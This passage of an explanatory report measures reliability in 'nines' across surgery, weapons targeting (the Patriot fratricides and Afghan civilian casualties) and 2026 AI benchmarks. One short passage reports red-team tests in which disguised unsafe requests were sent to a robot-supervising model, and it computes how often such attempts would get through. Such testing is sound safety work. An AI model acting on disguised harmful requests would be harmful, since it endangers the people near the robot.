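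Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus, Safran and Thales, distinguish three sources of error in learning. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training examples are only a sample of what the system will meet, and the training process may settle on a poor solution when a better one exists. A network can have all three problems while running exactly as built on perfect hardware, so the probability that a part will break down doesn't measure these errors.

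Extra channels also help less when they all run the same network. The Trident's three channels protected it because a fault would usually affect only one at a time, and the other two could outvote it. Three copies of the same network would misread the same runway in the same way, so voting would not catch the error.

The requirement is also difficult to write. Engineers use machine learning for tasks they can't easily program, such as recognising objects in an image, and for the same reason they can't easily specify the correct output for every input. Tests show only how the network performs on the images someone thought to collect. To keep the problem manageable, Delseny and colleagues consider only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. A system that kept learning in flight would differ from the one inspectors had approved.

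Learned components are easier to introduce into aircraft where their failures would do little harm. In EASA's rules for passenger-carrying air taxis, as Vincent describes them, a minor failure may happen once in 1,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one once in a billion, a difference of six nines. A network that suggests a diversion airport might face a weaker requirement than one that lands the aircraft, if pilots reliably reject its bad suggestions. Pilots who catch 99 out of 100 add two nines. But Learmount warns that very reliable systems can make pilots uncritical. A crew that caught only half of the bad suggestions would add 0.3 of a nine.

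## What would a machine have to match in surgery?

Surgery has no single human benchmark, because the risk of an operation depends on the procedure, the patient and the surgeon. *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, an analysis of national audit data, lists death rates from 0.07% in hospital after weight-loss surgery to 4.5% within 90 days of surgery for upper gut cancer. These rates correspond to 3.2 and 1.3 nines per operation. Counting deaths for 90 days instead of 30 lowers the figure for cancer surgery by 0.3 of a nine.

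Risk also varies between patients having the same operation. The most feared mistake in gallbladder removal is injuring the main bile duct, which a surgeon can confuse with the smaller duct leading to the gallbladder. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found bile duct injuries in 0.15% of low-risk patients and 0.33% of high-risk patients after ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, a difference of 0.3 nines.

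The surgeon's experience probably matters too, though it is harder to measure. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* traces 17 of 23 major injuries treated at one referral hospital to surgeons less than three years out of training. Those surgeons were about three times as likely as more experienced surgeons to injure the duct if they did half of all the operations, but no more likely if they did three-quarters.

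Few surgeons operate often enough for anyone to settle such questions from their individual records. The average weight-loss surgeon in the audit data had 75 cases. By the rule of three, 75 operations without a death suggest only that the death rate is below 4%, a limit nearly 60 times the national average. A useful benchmark therefore has to pool results from many surgeons.

### Rates for three outcomes

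| Outcome | Rate | One per | Nines per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after cosmetic surgery, Vance's figure | 0.0003% | 300,000 operations | 5.5 |
| Death after cosmetic surgery, medical review | 0.02% | 5,000 operations | 3.7 |
| Bile duct injury, keyhole surgery | 0.23% | 435 operations | 2.6 |
| Wrong-site surgery, median estimate | 0.0009% | 111,000 operations | 5.0 |
| Wrong-site surgery, highest estimate | 0.045% | 2,200 operations | 3.3 |

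The two death rates for cosmetic surgery differ by a factor of 60. The higher rate, one death per 5,000 operations, comes from *Plastic Surgery Complications*, a review for emergency doctors, which notes that people without training in plastic surgery, including some who are not doctors, perform a growing share of these procedures. Vance's rate, one per 300,000, is clearly too low for some clinics. *Deaths of U.S. Citizens Undergoing Cosmetic Surgery* counts 93 Americans who died in the Dominican Republic within three weeks of a cosmetic operation between 2009 and 2022, including 17 in the worst year. At Vance's rate, 17 deaths would mean about 5 million operations on Americans there that year, more than three times the number performed in the United States in 2015. At the higher rate, 17 deaths would mean 85,000 operations.

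The benchmark for bile duct injury depends on how severe an injury must be to count. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies, and injuries of any kind at 0.4% and 0.8%. Surgeons therefore achieve between 2.1 and 3.0 nines. The injury rate was 0.72% when surgeons operated through a robot and 0.23% in ordinary keyhole surgery, which makes the robotic operations half a nine less reliable. The gap was about the same for low-, medium- and high-risk patients, so the patients' measured risk does not explain it. These robots only follow the surgeon's hands, so the comparison suggests that new equipment can make surgery less reliable even when a person makes every decision.

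Wrong-site surgery includes operating on the wrong side, the wrong patient or the wrong part of the spine. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* cites a median estimate of 0.09 per 10,000 cases and warns that rates based on incident reports or insurance claims may be inaccurate. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* gives estimates of up to 4.5 per 10,000 and converts the range into 683 to 34,000 cases a year in the United States. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 95 reports of wrong-site surgery in 2017. In a survey of 138 neurosurgeons, a quarter admitted they had cut into the wrong side of a head at least once.

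Colleagues and checklists catch many of these mistakes. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* describes 427 reports from Pennsylvania, of which 56% were near misses. If hospitals had reported every case, catching the near misses would have added about 0.4 of a nine of reliability. A machine would need the same checks, because holding its instruments steady would not help if somebody had loaded another patient's scan.

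### Which deaths are due to the surgeon?

Many deaths after surgery result from the patient's disease, unpreventable complications or problems with the anaesthetic. *Unexpected deaths after endocrine surgery*, a national audit of thyroid, parathyroid and adrenal operations, separates some of these causes. Assessors found problems with the patient's care in 27 deaths, or 40% of the total, and judged 18 deaths preventable. Those figures imply about 67 deaths in all, among an estimated 98,120 operations in public hospitals. Reliability per operation is therefore 3.2 nines if every death counts as a failure, and 3.7 if only the preventable ones do.

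Even 3.7 nines probably understates the surgeons' reliability, because a preventable death can result from a late diagnosis or poor care on the ward. If surgeons' own errors caused a third of the 18 deaths, their benchmark would be 4.2 nines, one more than the figure based on the crude death rate.

A hospital could still compare total deaths with and without a machine, provided the patients were similar, but improvements would be hard to detect. Suppose surgeons' errors caused all 18 preventable deaths, and a machine halved them. Total deaths would fall by only 13%, or 0.06 of a nine. If the machine instead made ten times as many fatal errors as the surgeons, total deaths would more than triple, which the hospital would probably notice.

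Death certificates are a poor substitute for this kind of review. *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the United States* counts 470,098 such deaths from 1999 to 2024. The annual rate rose from 3.4 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 7.9 in 2021, then fell to 3.2 in 2024. It is very unlikely that surgeons became half as reliable by 2021 and then recovered by 2024, so something else must explain most of the rise and fall.

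### Errors per operation

Researchers also count surgeons' errors directly, as observers do in the cockpit. In observational clinical human reliability analysis, assessors go through a recording of an operation and classify each error. *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* defines a consequential error as one that has a bad result or prolongs the operation and needs a correction. *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, a review of 26 studies, reports 7,869 consequential errors in 719 operations, or about 11 per operation. Trainees made roughly twice as many technical errors as fully trained surgeons.

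The number of errors per operation depends heavily on how long the operation lasts. *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, a trial in gallbladder removal, found 92 errors in 99 operations that averaged 22 minutes of recorded surgery. *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a trial in rectal surgery, found 1,377 errors in 77 operations that averaged nearly five hours. Surgeons in the rectal trial made 19 times as many errors per operation but only 1.4 times as many per hour (3.6 against 2.6).

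Most of these errors do no lasting harm. At 0.9 errors per gallbladder removal and one bile duct injury in 435 operations, there are about 400 errors for each such injury. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* pools studies with death rates between 0.08% and 0.14%, which means roughly 700 to 1,200 errors per death, or about three nines between an error and a death. In flying, there are about 7.5 nines between an error and a fatal crash. Part of the difference comes from what is counted, since a missed callout is less serious than a punctured gallbladder, and some of the patients died of their disease. But a surgeon's instruments are already touching the patient, so a machine that took them over could not rely on nearly as much protection from its errors as an aircraft's crew and equipment provide.

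Error counts are only a rough guide to harm. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* cites one study that found no significant link between errors and complications, and another in which patients lost more blood when surgeons made more errors.

These studies also give some idea of how many chances for error an operation contains. Vance had guessed 200. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a Mexican study, divided each gallbladder removal into 30 steps and found errors in 22% of the steps. That is about seven times as many errors per operation as in the trial, but nearly all were repeated or additional steps. In the trial, three-quarters were errors of execution, such as a slip with an instrument.

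Two other calculations give different estimates of the number of chances for error. If people err once in every 100 to 1,000 actions, as in the general figures on human error, 0.9 errors would imply 90 to 930 chances. A quality-improvement analysis described in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* equates one major duct injury per 1,500 operations with 95 defects per million opportunities, which implies about seven opportunities per operation.

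Vance's 200 falls inside this range, but the range is wide enough to change the result by two nines. Surgeons achieve 2.6 nines per operation in avoiding bile duct injury. That equals 3.5 nines per chance if each operation has seven chances to cause the injury, 4.1 if it has 30, and 4.9 if it has 200. For cosmetic surgery, the death rate affects the result more than the guessed number of chances does. Assuming 30 chances and one death per 5,000 operations lowers Vance's figure from 7.8 nines per chance to 5.2. The higher death rate accounts for 1.8 of the 2.6 nines lost.

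### The robot that clipped and cut

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with a learned surgical system. The system operated on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen in training, and completed all eight procedures without anybody taking over the controls.

Every three seconds, one neural network processes recent camera images, selects the next step and determines whether the robot needs to correct itself. It outputs an instruction in ordinary words, such as to move the left gripper closer, which a second network converts into about two seconds of motion. The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations by people operating the robot. In some, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, such as after a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

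*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 tasks in each procedure. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then puts three clips on the gallbladder's duct and three on its artery, and cuts each tube once. It returns to its starting position after every clip or cut. Of the 136 tasks in the experiment, 64 were these returns and the other 72 involved touching tissue.

Eight successes in eight attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 31%, which is 0.5 nines of reliability. (The rule of three gives 38%, but it is only approximate for so few trials.) Counting the 136 tasks in those procedures adds no evidence about the procedure as a whole. With no failures, they put the bound at 2.2% per task, but a robot that failed 2.2% of its tasks would fail 31% of its 17-task procedures. Counting only the 72 tasks that touched tissue raises the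 per-task bound to 4.1%. The tasks are also not independent, because an awkward organ makes several of them harder.

A machine would need to perform about 1,300 operations without a bile duct injury to show with 95% confidence that it injures the duct no more often than surgeons do in ordinary keyhole operations. This injury rate is hard to measure even for surgeons, and the *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* cite the number of operations required as the main obstacle.

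The robot also had an easier job than a surgeon. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, told Science Friday that clipping and cutting is one of three large parts of the operation. Surgeons prevent most duct injuries before that step, by exposing both tubes and identifying each one. On the training organs, people did this for the robot and excluded about 10% of the organs because their tubes crossed or branched abnormally. If the team chose its test organs in the same way, the eight successes are weak evidence of how the robot would perform on patients whose anatomy is most likely to mislead a surgeon. People also loaded the clips and changed the instruments, and the organs had no blood flow or movement from breathing. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

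The most encouraging result is that the system corrected its own mistakes. In videos on the team's *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, or overshoots, and the planning network corrects it. That network chose the right next step 97% of the time. If each of the 17 tasks had depended on a single such choice, only about 60% of procedures would have succeeded, and the chance of eight successes in a row would have been less than 2%. The network usually has time to correct a wrong choice that lasts three seconds, but not if the scissors have already closed.

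### Autonomous surgery in 2026

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that used a learned system to remove the appendix from live rabbits. It cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue with a high-frequency current. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to indicate each phase, and could take control at any time. The robot finished in three of four animals and was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

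The system was worse at judging what to do next than at moving the instruments. Its estimate of the phase of the operation agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, because the camera images differed from those in its training data.

The table compares these results with three tests in which robots helped a surgeon by holding something out of the way. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

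| Task | Setting | Successes | Failure rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and cutting (2025) | Pig organs outside the body | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Removing the appendix, surgeon choosing the phase | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Grasping and holding back the bowel | Artificial abdomen | 17 of 20 | 34% |
| Grasping and holding back the bowel | Pig bowel outside the body | 12 of 15 | 44% |
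| Taking over a retractor from the surgeon | Artificial body | 39 of 50 | 34% |

The highest failure rate consistent with the perfect score of 2025 is almost the same as the highest consistent with 17 out of 20. The bowel results come from *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which also reports preliminary runs in live pigs. Two general-purpose robot models given the same task failed all 20 attempts. In *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained entirely in simulation grasped the retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, in 90% of trials but kept the wound properly open in only 78%.

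Machines have performed several other subtasks alone. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that separates the gallbladder from the liver, tested on pig livers outside the body. Yee and colleagues cite earlier robots that joined two ends of bowel, placed clips and picked up gauze in live animals. Humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two live animals in 2026, but surgeons controlled them remotely (UC San Diego, *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*). *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) records five pauses of more than three minutes to recalibrate or move the robot. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

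That review recommends starting with tasks such as steering the camera and holding tissue aside, which relieve the surgeon of routine work without replacing the surgeon's judgement. These tasks also need fewer nines, because the surgeon can usually take back a retractor when the robot loses its grip. A failure rate of one in five is mainly a nuisance there, but it would be intolerable in a robot that decided which duct to cut.

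## What would a machine have to match in deciding when to shoot?

Vance's estimate of eight nines per round for military shooters measures how rarely people kill somebody by accident while handling a weapon. A machine that replaced a soldier would also have to decide whom to shoot, which the estimate doesn't cover. In February 2010, an American sniper in Afghanistan shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The man was a local farmer. The shot hit where the sniper aimed, so the error was in choosing the target. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the case in a study of autonomous weapons and human judgment.

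Decisions about targets can go wrong in two ways. A wrong engagement is an attack on someone who should be spared, such as a civilian or a friendly soldier. A missed threat is a failure to attack a real enemy in time. Reducing one error often increases the other. For example, a machine that never fired would make no wrong engagements but would miss every threat.

The engagement decision is a better unit than the round for measuring either error. It covers every occasion on which somebody could have attacked a person, vehicle or aircraft, whether or not they did. Each is a separate chance to make a fatal mistake, like an encounter between a car and a pedestrian. Thirty rounds fired at one farmer are the result of one bad decision, and a count of rounds would miss the good decision of a soldier who recognises a child and lowers the rifle.

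### How often do soldiers choose the wrong target?

According to CNA, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%.

Neither figure is an error rate. If the Iraqis had caused twice as many American casualties, the friendly-fire share would have fallen from 17% to under 10%, even if Americans had made the same decisions. One mistake can also cause many casualties. At Nasiriyah, American aircrews were told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and their attacks killed at least 10 Marines who were there. If the 19 casualties include those Marines, more than half of them resulted from one false report.

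Soldiers' reliability can't be calculated without knowing how often they correctly held their fire, and that number is missing. Ten wrong engagements would mean two nines of reliability if they came from 1,000 decisions, and six nines if they came from 10 million. Casualty records don't show which is the case, and they also omit wrong engagements that hurt nobody.

When police officers in an experiment decide whether to shoot at images of armed and unarmed people, researchers can count both how often they shoot an unarmed person and how often they fail to shoot an armed one, because the researchers know who is armed. But if half of the images show a gun, the error rates don't apply to a patrol where almost nobody has one. The officers also know they can't be shot during the experiment.

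Some of the errors in CNA's study began long before anyone aimed a weapon. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position used in earlier attacks. The soldiers saw no headscarves and took the four for men, and they thought one had a weapon slung over his back. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to hold it. The soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four others, one more person than the soldiers had counted.

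In Uruzgan province in 2010, a helicopter strike on a group of vehicles caused 23 civilian casualties. A drone crew had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, so haste does not explain the strike. Analysts watching the same video told the drone crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground who decided on the attack never heard this. A machine that could see better than the helicopter pilots but received the same report would not have helped much.

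From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan reduced such errors by making decisions earlier. They studied normal civilian life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent increase in friendly casualties or loss of effectiveness. A machine would therefore have to match the record of a whole organisation, including its planners and analysts, and that record can improve even if soldiers get no better at recognising a rifle.

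### Ten combatants among 10,000 people

Even an accurate machine can select mostly civilians as targets if combatants are rare. Suppose a recogniser scans 10,000 people, of whom 10 are combatants, and correctly classifies 99% of each group. On average, it will flag 9.9 combatants and about 100 of the 9,990 civilians. If a weapon fired at everyone flagged, 91% of its targets would be civilians.

The table shows what happens if the recogniser gets better at sparing civilians and still finds 99% of combatants.

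| Nines per civilian seen | Civilians flagged | Combatants flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

For 99% of the targets it fires at to be combatants (two nines), a machine must recognise 99.999% of the civilians it sees as civilians (five nines), because there are about a thousand civilians for each combatant. If there were 10,000 civilians for each combatant, it would need six nines. On a battlefield with no civilians the problem would disappear, so a recogniser's test score means little until we know where the army will use it.

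Overall accuracy is especially misleading here. A machine that classified everybody as a civilian would be correct for 9,990 of the 10,000 people, which is three nines. Its overall accuracy would be higher than the 99% recogniser's, but it would never identify a combatant.

If the system had to identify a person as a combatant in two independent looks, it would flag one civilian instead of 100, but it would miss 2% of the combatants instead of 1%. Repeated images of the same person are no more independent than a car's camera frames, so a useful second check needs different information, such as what people normally do in that place.

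### The Patriot missiles of 2003

The same problem arose with the US Army's Patriot air defence system in Iraq. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

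Unlike the infantry records, an official inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, gives a rough count of the occasions on which Patriot could have fired at a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The last row of the table is based on an assumed 2 million.

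| Unit | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 11 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Coalition sortie | 41,000 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Possible observation of a friendly aircraft | 2 million (assumed) | 2 | 6.0 |

Even with six nines per observation, 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft. There were over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, an even greater imbalance than in the example of the 10,000 people. To bring wrong engagements down to 1% of the total, Patriot would have needed about 5.7 nines per sortie, 1.3 more than it had. All these figures are rough because there were only two cases. The 95% interval for the underlying share of wrong engagements runs from 2% to 52%.

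Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so it missed no threats. But nine cases are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 28%.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the classification rules were too broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

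The crew checked the classification by sending the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself. They got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment. But the computer had also used the missing reply as evidence that the object was hostile, so one fault had defeated both the machine's classification and the human check on it. This is called a common-cause failure. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little other information about aircraft nearby.

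After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution failed eleven days later. Radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The units under its command were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot fired within seconds, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but according to CNA, the operator had not been monitoring the available information.

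Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, was not surprised. Tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this finding. He argues that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. A general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operators did not correct the system in the two most serious cases, but the Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of false alarms that crews rejected, so nobody can calculate from it how many nines the operators added overall.

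The Air Force responded by taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This made wrong engagements less likely but missed threats more likely, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, and Hawley considers it lucky that the Iraqis fired no more ballistic missiles.

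### Could a machine err less than a frightened soldier?

Human judgment failed in all of these cases, and fear or the expectation of an attack contributed to some of them. A machine has no life to protect, so commanders could order it to hold fire until somebody shot at it, and they would lose at most some equipment. Few would ask that of a soldier. A machine could also combine reports of the kind that people failed to pass on in Uruzgan. These are good reasons to think that machines might eventually fire wrongly less often than people do.

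The argument is weaker when the machine is protecting somebody. If it waits for certainty, the people it is protecting may die, so its designers must weigh the same two errors as a soldier does. The Patriot battery fired at the Tornado in self-defence, and automating the classification did not make it wait any longer before firing.

CNA proposes that governments settle the question by comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires to protect civilians. CNA suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water or in air defence. However, air defence is riskier than it sounds, because Patriot's problem was that there were too many friendly aircraft.

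A fair comparison between a machine and a person would need similar missions and a count of decisions not to fire. Patriot's record can't replace that comparison, because engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, and a modern system that learned from examples might do better or worse. A high score on a set of military images wouldn't be enough either, unless the images included people trying to deceive the system and civilians in realistic proportions.

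Machines can also help without choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting experts hope for software that checks a proposed target against public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. Too many false alarms could make people miss threats, but the software could not start an attack by itself.

### The dispute of 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable.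 His objection was therefore to the current state of the technology and the lack of safeguards.

Amodei compared AI with the judgment that trained troops show every day, but he gave no failure rate for either, so he did not show how many nines separate them. His conclusion is still reasonable as a precaution, because whoever wants to field the weapon should bear the burden of proof.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", but it does not address reliability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

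US policy sets a standard for human involvement but does not quantify it. A 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, 2026). The memorandum also calls for military AI to be reliable and for agencies to test it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (quoted by AP). That would require wrong engagements to be rare, but he did not give an acceptable rate.

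The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The future systems that a person would monitor resemble Patriot's automatic mode, in which a person could object only after noticing an error.

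ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, argues that autonomy is most useful when events move fast or communications fail, but that in those same conditions AI models are most fragile and operators are most inclined to trust them. If that is right, a reliability figure measured in calm conditions would be too high for the missions that most need autonomy.

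After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers the start of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack and still leave individual decisions to shoot to machines.

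## How often do general-purpose AI models fail?

Amodei gave no failure rate when he called frontier AI systems too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but there are measured failure rates for other kinds of work. Unlike a driverless car's software, general-purpose models are not trained for a single job, and businesses use them for everything from research to factory work. In the late-2026 results below, they achieve between 0.2 and 2.3 nines of reliability per task.

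| System | What counts as one task | Success rate | Nines per task | 95% range in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Resisting a disguised unsafe request to a robot | 99.5% | 2.3 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, with web search | Physics calculation | 49 of 50 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting parts in a factory | 96% | 1.4 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, without web search | Physics calculation | 46 of 50 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
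| GPT-6.2 Astra | Household or industrial job with a simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| OpenAI's coding agents | Research task of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 0.3 | |
| OpenAI's coding agents | Research task of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 0.2 | |

The physics problems come from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Physicists contributed 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. It attempted the set only once, so its true failure rate could be as low as 1 in 2,000 or as high as 1 in 9.

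The factory robot took metal brackets out of bins at two Mercedes-Benz plants and put them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports 96% success but not the number of trials. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true failure rate could be as high as 20%, but 960 successes out of 1,000 would rule out a rate much above 5%. It is also unclear what counts as one trial. If the figure is per bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of ten correctly 66% of the time.

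The best score in the table is for refusing harmful orders. Google DeepMind disguised unsafe requests to a robot in hundreds of ways, and Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them. An earlier model resisted 82%, so the gain was 1.6 nines. If each request succeeds or fails independently, somebody who tried 100 of them would still have a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

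An average over different tasks can hide very uneven results. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of four tasks, including playing a toy piano and walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six, and never got an item of laundry into the washing machine.

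OpenAI's agents are just as uneven when they work for the company's own researchers. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, they succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs a model. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March, a gain of only 0.15 nines. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

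### Why test scores rarely pass three nines

A test needs many items to show many nines. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 50 physics problems would support only 1.2 nines, and one on MNIST's 10,000 test images of handwritten digits would support only 3.5. The ensemble that got nine of those images wrong had 3.0 nines, with a 95% range from 2.8 to 3.4.

Wrong labels further limit the reliability a test can measure. If 3.3% of a test's labels are wrong, the average in the study of ten test sets described earlier, a model that always gave the right answer would score 96.7%, or 1.5 nines. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the physicists who had set those problems checked again and found the errors in their own solutions. If there had been three such problems and nobody had checked, the score would have been 92%, or 1.1 nines instead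 of 1.7. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded other physics benchmarks also found faulty evaluations, and that models were already close to the maximum score on some leading benchmarks.

Some questions have no single right answer. Two of the physics problems left some conventions unspecified, so the marking scheme had to accept more than one result. The only problem that GPT-6 Astra failed with web search asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution plays on the wording of the question. No other agent solved it either. Without that problem, the score would be 49 out of 49, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

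Faulty questions matter more as models improve. In a test of 1,000 questions, ten faulty ones make little difference to the score of a model with one nine, which fails 100. But they could account for nearly all the apparent failures of a model with three nines, which really fails only one.

Test designers also prefer questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Scores therefore tend to fall whenever a harder test replaces an old one, even though the models have improved. Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems for being too easy for AI, so their result is a better guide to ordinary physics calculations.

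### The same task several times

A single attempt doesn't show whether a model will succeed next time. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That success rate is 0.4 nines. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

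Agents seem to fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks every time, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

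Running an agent several times and taking a vote among its answers may help with tasks that it solves most of the time. Even six successes in a row on one task are not strong evidence that the agent will always succeed, because they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% on that task.

### How long a task can a model complete?

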